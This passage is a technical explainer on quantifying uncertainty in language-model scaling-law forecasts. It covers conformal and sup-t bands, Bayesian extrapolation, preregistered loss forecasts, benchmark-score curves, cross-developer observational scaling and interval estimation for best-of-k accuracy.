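This law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests that held out the largest compute budgets or the largest data sets. In the compute test on the Chinchilla runs, its typical error was 0.8 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the floor law. These tests extrapolate only as far as the top tenth or so of each data set, which is much less far than laboratories usually need. A ladder trained entirely on new text would give almost no information about the overfitting term, so the laboratory would have to train some small runs on repeated data to estimate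 it.

According to *Universal scaling law* (2026), Microsoft AI repeated data in the small runs of its MAI-Base-2 ladder to match the repetition in longer training. The small runs and the large run are then equally short of new data, so a scaling law that depends only on compute can include the effect of that shortage.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction, the method behind Bryant and Liu's band for new runs, sets the width of an interval from past errors. In the simplest version, a laboratory fits its law and measures the absolute error of its predictions, in log loss, on n runs held out of the fit. For 90 percent coverage, the half-width is the error ranked ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉ from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The method works even if the errors aren't normally distributed and the fitted formula is wrong, but it requires exchangeability, which means that the next error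 is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors.

*Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) tested this on simulated data resembling the Pythia models. At compute levels beyond the fitted range, ordinary 95 percent least-squares intervals had a joint coverage of 61.3 percent, while the paper's conformal intervals, with a target of 90 percent, had a joint coverage of 89.7 percent.

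The least-squares intervals were pointwise, so some shortfall in joint coverage is inevitable. A sup-t band would repair that part. How large it is depends on what the intervals had to contain:

- If they had to contain the true curve, and a pure power law is correct, joint scoring costs very little. In the nine-run example, a pointwise band from 10^22 to 10^26 contains the whole line 93 percent of the time, because errors at distant compute levels are almost perfectly correlated.
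- If a law with a floor is correct, three coefficients are uncertain and the joint coverage could be as low as 72 percent. Joint scoring would then account for at most 23 of the 34 missing points.
- If they had to contain new runs, intervals for the curve are too narrow from the start. In the nine-run example, three new runs at 10^22.5, 10^23 and 10^23.5 would all land inside the pointwise band only about 53 percent of the time, even though the line is right. That problem calls for a prediction band.

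A sup-t band alone would therefore probably not raise the coverage from 61 to 95 percent. The rest of the shortfall has to come from run-to-run noise, an unreliable estimate of that noise or a wrong formula. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive that least-squares intervals cover too little when the extrapolation distance exceeds the size of the residuals, but distance alone can't cause this. With the right formula and independent normal errors of constant size, a least-squares prediction interval has exact coverage at any distance, because its standard error grows with distance.

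Bukkapatnam and Karuturi prove that the conformal intervals have marginal coverage, which is an average over single new runs. The joint coverage of 89.7 percent comes from the simulation and doesn't follow from the theorem. If three new runs had independent errors and each interval had 90 percent coverage, all three intervals would contain their runs' results only 73 percent of the time.

Runs at larger compute may also not be exchangeable with the calibration runs. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a review, states that conformal intervals guarantee neither coverage at a particular input nor good behavior outside the range of the calibration data. In the nine-run example, suppose the laboratory fits the line to the nine runs and calibrates a 90 percent interval on many additional runs of the same sizes. At 10^24, where the error in the slope matters more, the interval contains a new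 run about 78 percent of the time if the true curve is a line, and almost never if it is the curve with the hidden floor.

Bryant and Liu try to preserve exchangeability by calibrating on forecasts of larger runs from smaller ones, the same direction as the extrapolation. Their first fit uses the smallest 40 percent of the runs, and they raise this cutoff in steps of 5 percentage points until it passes 85 percent. The interval leaves out 5 percent of the recorded forecast errors at each end, so it can be lopsided. If the formula has consistently predicted losses that are too low, the interval shifts upward. A sup-t band can't do this because it is always centered on the fitted curve.

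The method needs a large ladder. With 5 percent at each end, the limits are infinite unless there are at least 19 recorded errors. Repeated cutoffs can produce that many from a short ladder, but the errors aren't independent because they come from the same few runs. The cutoffs also need to leave gaps as wide as the real extrapolation, so a ladder that spans a factor of 100 can't test an extrapolation by a factor of 300.

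Even a well-matched calibration relies on the curve continuing to bend as it has so far. The best forecasts in *Meta Models*, from a network trained for small tables of data, had average errors of at most about 0.006 at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, but an error of 0.032 for the only run at 10^23. An interval calibrated on the errors at the two lower levels would probably have missed that run, though the large error could be partly chance because it comes from a single run.

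### Bayesian extrapolation

A Bayesian forecast can include bends that the data don't rule out. The researcher assigns a prior probability to every shape the curve might have, then uses the runs to update these probabilities. The hard part is writing down a realistic prior and calculating with it.

Lee's team avoids most of the calculation with a prior-data fitted network, which learns to extrapolate from artificial curves. It works as follows:

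1. Draw a random curve from the prior and add noise to it.
2. Cut the curve at some point. Give the network the part before the cut, and ask for a probability distribution for each later value.
3. Adjust the network to raise the probability it assigned to the values that came next.
4. Repeat with other curves, 1.6 million in all.

A network that did this perfectly would give the exact Bayesian forecast under the prior. After training, the network forecasts each curve in one pass, without refitting. The prior has three kinds of curve: some fall smoothly, some fall with one to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again.

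The forecasts were more accurate than the other methods' on most of the data sets. On the language-model collection, the typical error in the logarithm was 0.027, against 0.041 for the best formula fitted in the usual way. To measure calibration, Lee's team compared the stated confidence of each interval with the share of results that fell inside it, and averaged the squared differences. The network had the best score on three of the four groups of curves, but its scores of 0.05 to 0.11 correspond to typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points. These gaps may exaggerate the miscalibration. The later points on a curve tend to fall inside or outside an interval together, so even a perfectly calibrated method scores poorly if the score is calculated curve by curve.

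The more serious limitation is that the prior leaves out falling trends that break after the data end. When an artificial curve had only falling segments, Lee and colleagues always placed the cut in the last one, so the network learned that such breaks don't happen. They chose this deliberately, because almost anything could follow such a break, and allowing for it led to very wide intervals and poor predictions. The one clear failure in their examples is a curve that was falling at the cut and then rose.

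They also adjusted the prior by hand until its curves looked like real ones from several fields, so the results partly depend on how closely the test curves resembled those. Adding breaks and rising segments to the prior helped greatly with double descent but slightly lowered the probability that the network assigned to the correct values on simpler language curves.

For the nine runs, the upper limit of a 95 percent interval for the curve at 10^24 FLOP depends heavily on the prior probability of a break. If the laboratory assumes there will be no break, the limit is about 2 percent above the fitted line. Suppose instead that it believes there is a 5 percent chance that the exponent halves somewhere between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, with every point on the log scale equally likely. The limit is then about 6 percent above the line. With a 20 percent chance, it is about 11 percent above. The laboratory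 can't use the nine runs to choose between these probabilities, but a record of how often earlier scaling curves broke could help.

### What a successful forecast shows

The best evidence about bends comes from training the large model. Marin's Delphi forecast, from May 2026, is the clearest example because the team registered it in advance. Marin then trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 628 billion tokens, using 333 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The model's loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast.

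This is strong evidence against a large bend in that curve. If the exponent had been 0.05 and had halved just above the fitted runs, the loss at 10^23 would have been about 16 percent higher. An error of 0.2 percent over a 333-fold increase corresponds to a change of only about 0.0003 in the average exponent. Because the prediction was registered, the team also could not have adjusted its formula or fitting window after seeing the answer.

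The Marin Community's forecast can't show that a band would have had the right coverage. The group describes the forecast as a single number with no interval, and any band extending more than 0.2 percent on each side would have contained the result. A band with 50 percent coverage contains the result half the time. After one success, the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence limit for coverage is 5 percent. Showing in the same way that coverage exceeds 95 percent would take 59 independent forecasts in a row without a miss.

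The 0.2 percent error may also be partly luck. With the noise of the nine-run ladder, a straight-line forecast at 300 times the largest run would come that close only about 10 percent of the time, even if the true trend were straight. Delphi had more runs and probably less noise, since its results varied little across repeated seeds. Still, *Meta Models* reports an average error of 0.018 for the team's forecasts of all seven large runs. That would equal 0.2 percent only if the loss were about 9, which is far too high for models of this size, so the forecast for the largest run was more accurate than the team's average if both figures refer to the same kind of loss.

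Other long extrapolations have succeeded. *Universal scaling law* reports a forecast for MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, that came within 0.3 percent of the final loss at about 130 times the compute of its ladder. However, the fit included three early checkpoints from the large run itself, which would have corrected an error in the height of the curve. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models that used up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP and tested it on five later models, the largest using more than 100 times as much. The measured losses followed the predicted curves.

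These cases make it more plausible that a carefully controlled recipe can follow one smooth curve over another two or more powers of ten. But researchers chose to publish these cases, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail.

Marin has registered at least one more forecast. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports a predicted loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token. The run finished with a lower loss, which is good for the model, but a two-sided band would count the result as a miss if the loss was below the band's lower limit. A record of coverage requires registering an interval along with each predicted loss before training.

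## Do the same bands work for capability scores?

Laboratories want a lower loss mainly because they expect it to bring more useful abilities. They measure those abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. A sup-t band for these scores is built the same way as one for loss, but scores have upper and lower limits, their errors vary in size, and their curves are less regular than loss curves.

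### Scores between chance and the ceiling

Suppose the laboratory tests its nine hypothetical runs on 300 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing gives 25 percent and a perfect model gets 100. Suppose the true curve is

p = 0.25 + 0.75·q, with ln(q/(1 − q)) = x − 21

where p is the expected score, x is log10 C, and q is the score corrected for guessing, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect model. The quantity ln(q/(1 − q)) is called the logit of q. It can take any value, so a straight line on the logit scale never takes the score past either limit. A straight line through the nine scores themselves would reach 103 percent at 10^24 FLOP.

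If the questions are a random sample, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, and the score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/300).

| Compute | Expected score | Standard error of one run's score | Equivalent error in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 28.6% | 2.6 points | 0.77 |
| 10^20 | 45.2% | 2.9 points | 0.19 |
| 10^22 | 79.8% | 2.3 points | 0.16 |
| 10^24 | 96.4% | 1.1 points | 0.32 |

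Near chance, a large change in the logit barely changes the score, so the smallest run contains very little information about the line. Ordinary least squares on the logits would give that run far too much weight. The run also has about a 10 percent chance of scoring 25 percent or less, where the logit of q doesn't exist. The laboratory can avoid both problems by fitting the curve with maximum likelihood, using the binomial probability of each run's number of right answers.

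The fitted logit at 10^24 then has a standard error of 0.24. The critical value for a band from 10^18 to 10^24 is 2.44, so the limits at 10^24 are 3 ± 0.58. These convert to scores of 93.9 and 98.0 percent, around a fitted score of 96.4 percent. The conversion keeps the simultaneous coverage because the score curve is inside the converted band exactly when the logit curve is inside the original one.

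The ceiling remains a problem on the logit scale, because benchmarks contain ambiguous and wrongly labelled questions and even an ideal model may score below 100 percent. If the laboratory fits the ceiling as a third coefficient, the standard error of the fitted score at 10^24 rises from 0.8 to about 10 points. The best of the nine runs scores only about 80 percent, so the ladder contains little information about where the curve levels off. Estimating a loss floor involves the same difficulty.

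A flat score is also harder to interpret than a flat loss. The expected score rises by only 2.2 points between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and by the same amount between 10^17 and 10^18. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.3 points in the higher range and 3.6 in the lower. Comparing two runs in either range would therefore usually show no significant improvement, even though the logit rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute.

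Finally, the binomial formula includes the error that comes from which 300 questions are in the benchmark. All nine runs share this error, and it doesn't matter if the laboratory cares only about those questions. The formula leaves out the variation between training runs, which can be much larger for scores than for loss.

### Runs that split into two groups

A band for the average score is most useful if a typical run scores near the average. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found tasks where typical runs don't. They trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds, then tested the models on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned to handle longer numbers and a group that had not. With the same data and settings, some seeds gave a smooth curve across sizes and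 others gave a sudden jump. The share of successful runs mostly changed gradually, even where the most common score jumped.

The same split appeared in a 500-million-parameter language model. Zhao's team reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, and continued training each copy on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the mixture, one group of copies scored 25 percent or more, and the other scored near zero because those copies didn't answer in the required format. Scores can therefore fall below chance, which the correction for guessing treats as the lowest possible score. Copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around chance or better.

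Some researchers attribute sudden jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. That can't be the whole explanation here, because Zhao and colleagues also found two groups when they measured the loss on the answers. Their experiment doesn't show how common such splits are in ordinary ladders, because they deliberately looked near the point where the ability appears, and because resetting two layers differs from training from scratch.

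Suppose half the runs at some size score 25 percent and half score 60. The average is 42.5 percent, but no run scores close to that. A 95 percent prediction interval based on the normal distribution would run from about 8 to 77 percent and wouldn't help with planning. The laboratory would do better to estimate the probability of success and the average score of successful runs separately. That takes many runs. Even with ten seeds at one size, an estimated success rate of 50 percent has a standard error of 16 percentage points. A laboratory with only one run per size can't detect the split.

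### How often scores follow a simple curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend. The 2025 paper compares scores with loss on held-out text rather than with compute, so these failures would arise even if a scaling law predicted the loss perfectly.

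The pattern also depended on the experimental setup. Ten of the tasks have results from a second collection of models, and Lourie's team shows three whose curves differ between the two collections. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores changed direction in one collection and followed a clean trend in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend seemed to be missing from one collection because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. So a trend can appear to be absent just because the range of models was too narrow, and the 39 percent isn't a fixed property of the tasks.

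Even the choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison. Among models with the same score on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, those trained on the RedPajama data set had a higher loss on C4, another data set, than those trained on C4, but a lower loss on program code.

A sup-t band widens to account for noisy scores, but it doesn't allow for a score that jumps or changes direction beyond the data, because the fitted formula excludes such curves.

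Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report much better results from fitting scores directly to compute. Their law is

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is the score, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Taking logarithms again gives ln(−ln Q) = ln A − α·ln C. This is a straight line, so the straight-line band would work with ln(−ln Q) on the vertical axis, as long as the fit allows for unequal errors. Converting back keeps the score between 0 and 1.

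Krajewski's team at Apple trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on twelve benchmarks. The team fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on the mathematics test GSM8K. A law with one break had an average error of 2.5 points. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an error of 1.5 points. A two-step method, which predicts the loss on the correct answers and then the score from that loss, had errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points. The team attributes these larger errors to the second step amplifying errors from the first.

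The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they differed in setup and in which tasks they counted. Krajewski and colleagues used well-known benchmarks and one training recipe. For these forecasts, they held the ratio of tokens to parameters constant and extrapolated by less than a factor of ten. They also found that extrapolation becomes reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task. When they trained on C4 alone, they fitted the law only to the eight benchmarks on which models scored more than 10 points above chance. Lourie and colleagues counted every task in the collection, including those on which small models had not yet begun to improve.

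The Apple team also left out runs that scored within 5 points of chance, because their results were noisy. Selecting runs by their scores can introduce a small bias. With 300 questions and chance at 25 percent, a run whose true score is exactly 30 percent would pass this cutoff half the time, and when it did, its score would be about 2 points too high on average. A laboratory can avoid this by selecting runs by a minimum compute level instead of a minimum score.

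The choice of formula can matter more than sampling error. If the laboratory fits Krajewski's law to the expected scores of the nine hypothetical runs, the fitted curve predicts about 92.6 percent at 10^24, which is below the sup-t band around the logit curve. Yet with 300 questions and no noise other than binomial, a test of fit would reject Krajewski's law only about a quarter of the time.

Krajewski's team reports average errors but no calibrated prediction intervals. An average error of 2 points doesn't show how often a forecast misses by 6.

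### Predictors that learn from past runs

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide intervals without choosing a formula for the curve. They trained a neural network on the histories of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. The network takes the scores from the first 20 percent of a new run, along with the probabilities that the partly trained model assigns to words in held-out text, and predicts five quantiles of the score at any later point in the run.

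The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve that predicts scores from the loss, although Hu's team gave the logistic curve the true future loss, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The network's interval between the 10 and 90 percent quantiles should contain 80 percent of outcomes, and it contained 77.6 percent. The same interval from a version of the network that saw only past scores contained 74.6 percent.

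These intervals are slightly too narrow, but their coverage is close to the target, which is a good result for a method that assumes no particular curve. But they are pointwise, and Hu and colleagues don't report how often the intervals contain all of a run's later scores together. The percentages are also averages over many tasks and models, so good coverage on familiar models could hide poor coverage on unfamiliar ones. Hu and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction to add a guarantee, which would still depend on new runs resembling the old ones.

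The forecasts also differ from a scaling law's in that they follow a single model through its training, whereas researchers use a ladder to predict a larger model's performance before training it.

### Models from different developers

Outside researchers can rarely train a ladder, so they often plot published models from many developers against compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) covers 77 models from 21 families, where a family is one developer's models of different sizes. It combines eight benchmarks into a single measure of general ability. Within each family plotted, this measure rose almost linearly with log compute, but the slope varied between families from 0.13 to 0.58 per tenfold increase in compute.

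A single line through all the models would fit few of these families well. At 10^23 FLOP, the line for Meta's Llama 2 family gives an ability of 0.12. Meta's older OPT family would need more than 100 times as much compute to reach that level, if its line continued that far.

Models in the same family also share data and methods, so they aren't independent measurements. If errors around a common curve had a correlation of 0.7 within each family, the 77 models would estimate the curve's average height only about as precisely as 27 independent ones. The laboratory's remedy, which treats each family as a cluster, works better here than in a short ladder because there are 21 clusters instead of three.

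Compute is often an estimate too. Ruan and colleagues calculated it as 6ND from published model sizes (N) and amounts of training data (D). Random errors in compute make a fitted slope too shallow. If the models' true log10 C has a standard deviation of 1 and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, the slope is about 8 percent too small. The usual standard error doesn't account for this bias.

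The largest problem is that newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. In a simple linear model, the slope over compute is

pooled slope = effect of tenfold compute + effect of one year × years per tenfold compute

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises the logit of a score by 0.5, a year of better methods also raises it by 0.5, and the compute of new models grows tenfold every two years. The pooled slope is then 1.5 per tenfold increase in compute, three times the effect of compute alone, because it includes two years of better methods. Adding more models would narrow the sup-t band, but the band would be around the wrong slope for deciding how much compute to buy.

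Adding the release date to the regression separates the effects of date and compute only if some models depart from the usual pattern of newer models using more compute. If date and log compute had a correlation of 0.9, including the date would make the standard error of the compute slope about 2.3 times as large.

The effect of date can be large. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models to estimate the score that only the best 2 percent exceed. For models with 13 billion parameters, that score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose from 3 percent at the earliest dates in the data to 94 percent at the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15 to 52 percent.

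They also fitted S-shaped curves to this score as a function of compute. On four of six benchmarks, when a curve fitted to one period was applied to the next, the share of models below it stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. That tolerance is loose, because it allows up to 4 percent of models above the curve, twice the intended share. The comparison used only compute levels that both periods covered, so it doesn't test extrapolation to larger models. Many of the models are modified versions of the same base model and share its compute value, so there are again fewer independent points than models.

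### Trends over time

Many published trends use release date as the horizontal axis. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That was when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 136.6 on the index, with a 90 percent interval from 133.0 to 138.0. Two years at 14 points a year from that score would bring the record to about 165, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026.

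Each interval describes the uncertainty in one model's score, so it can't serve as a band for the trend. It doesn't account for the choice of starting date or the effect of keeping only record scores, some of which are partly luck. It also can't show how much of the rise came from compute. A steady trend over time could continue with less compute if methods improved faster, or it could stop if spending stopped.

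Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (2026) tests for a change in the trend on four measures. Three accelerated. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index built from a programming benchmark called WeirdML. Epoch AI points out that this index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a change.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a different measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubles every 196.5 days over the whole period. In the previous version, the doubling time was 195.8 days, with an interval from 162 to 223. Over two years, that interval corresponds to an increase of between 10-fold and 23-fold.

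METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the main sources of error in the horizons themselves. The test has only about 230 tasks, and the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. METR's intervals include this error. Part of the error shifts all the horizons together, because every model is tested on the same tasks, and that part has little effect on the doubling time. METR lists the choice of a logistic curve for the success rate as a separate source of uncertainty.

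Saturation makes the newest models the hardest to measure, because they fail few tasks. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 forum post, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, and the lower limit is a little under half. The post adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than those for shorter tasks.

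### Accuracy against the number of answers

Simultaneous bands work well when researchers can measure every point on a curve repeatedly. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, September 2026) studies such a curve, which shows how accuracy changes with k when a finished model answers a question k times and a scoring rule picks the best answer. Someone who chooses k after looking at the whole curve needs a band that covers every k at once.

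The model generates each answer separately, so the answers to a given question are independent by design. The band also needs no formula for the curve and no extrapolation, because researchers observe the curve at every value of k up to the largest. It therefore avoids the main weaknesses of a scaling-law band.

Sarkar and Baichoo reduced the cost by separating two kinds of variation. If θ is the overall accuracy at some k and p(x) is the accuracy on question x, then

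θ(1 − θ) = average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) + variance of p(x) between questions

With 64 answers, about three quarters of the variance was typically between questions. A benchmark is a fixed list, so a method that visits every question equally often doesn't have to pay for that part. It still has to measure the remaining variance, and it does so with pairs:

1. Generate two new sequences of answers to every question, and record whether the selected answer is right at each k.
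2. Count the questions on which the two sequences disagree. If A and B are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average of (A − B)² is exactly 2p(1 − p), so disagreements measure the variance within questions directly.
3. Update the interval for each k, using a bound that stays valid however often the researchers check it.
4. Stop extending the sequences to values of k whose intervals are already narrow enough, and repeat until every interval is.

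This band divides the permitted error among the values of k, as a Bonferroni band does, so it isn't a sup-t band. It is also designed to have a fixed width instead of a fixed number of standard errors. Its advantage is guaranteed coverage in finite samples, without a normal approximation.

Sarkar and Baichoo tested the method on 100 MMLU-Pro questions with up to 64 answers each. They wanted a 95 percent band extending 3.1 points on each side. The paired method needed 79,133 answers on average and cost $1.91, while a standard design with a fixed sample size would have needed 192,000 answers and cost $4.61. They built 18 bands, including bands for two other ways of using several answers. All 18 contained the reference curve, which they estimated from 409,448 separate answers.

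The bands also supported useful conclusions. Picking the answer with the highest average probability under the model raised accuracy only from 73.6 to 76.7 percent. The share of questions with a right answer among the 64 was at least 12.5 points higher than that accuracy, so the model often produced a right answer that the scoring rule did not pick.

The saving depends on the precision required. With a band twice as wide, the paired method was less efficient than the most efficient competing method on all 185 test sets, because it always begins with two complete rounds. The band covers only the listed questions. To cover all questions of the same kind, Sarkar and Baichoo widen it by an amount that depends on the number of questions. With 100 questions, 64 values of k and a further 5 percent chance of error, this adds about 20 points on each side. Reducing that to 3.1 points would take about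 4,000 questions.

Only one part of this method is practical for a scaling ladder. If a laboratory trains two models with independent seeds at each size, half the squared difference between their results estimates the run-to-run variance without assuming a curve. The rest of the method needs many more repeats, and a laboratory that could afford those for a scaling ladder would not need to extrapolate. The 79,133 answers amount to about 12 complete passes through the benchmark, and each answer cost a few thousandths of a cent. Repeating a scaling ladder that often would mean training the largest model about a dozen times.
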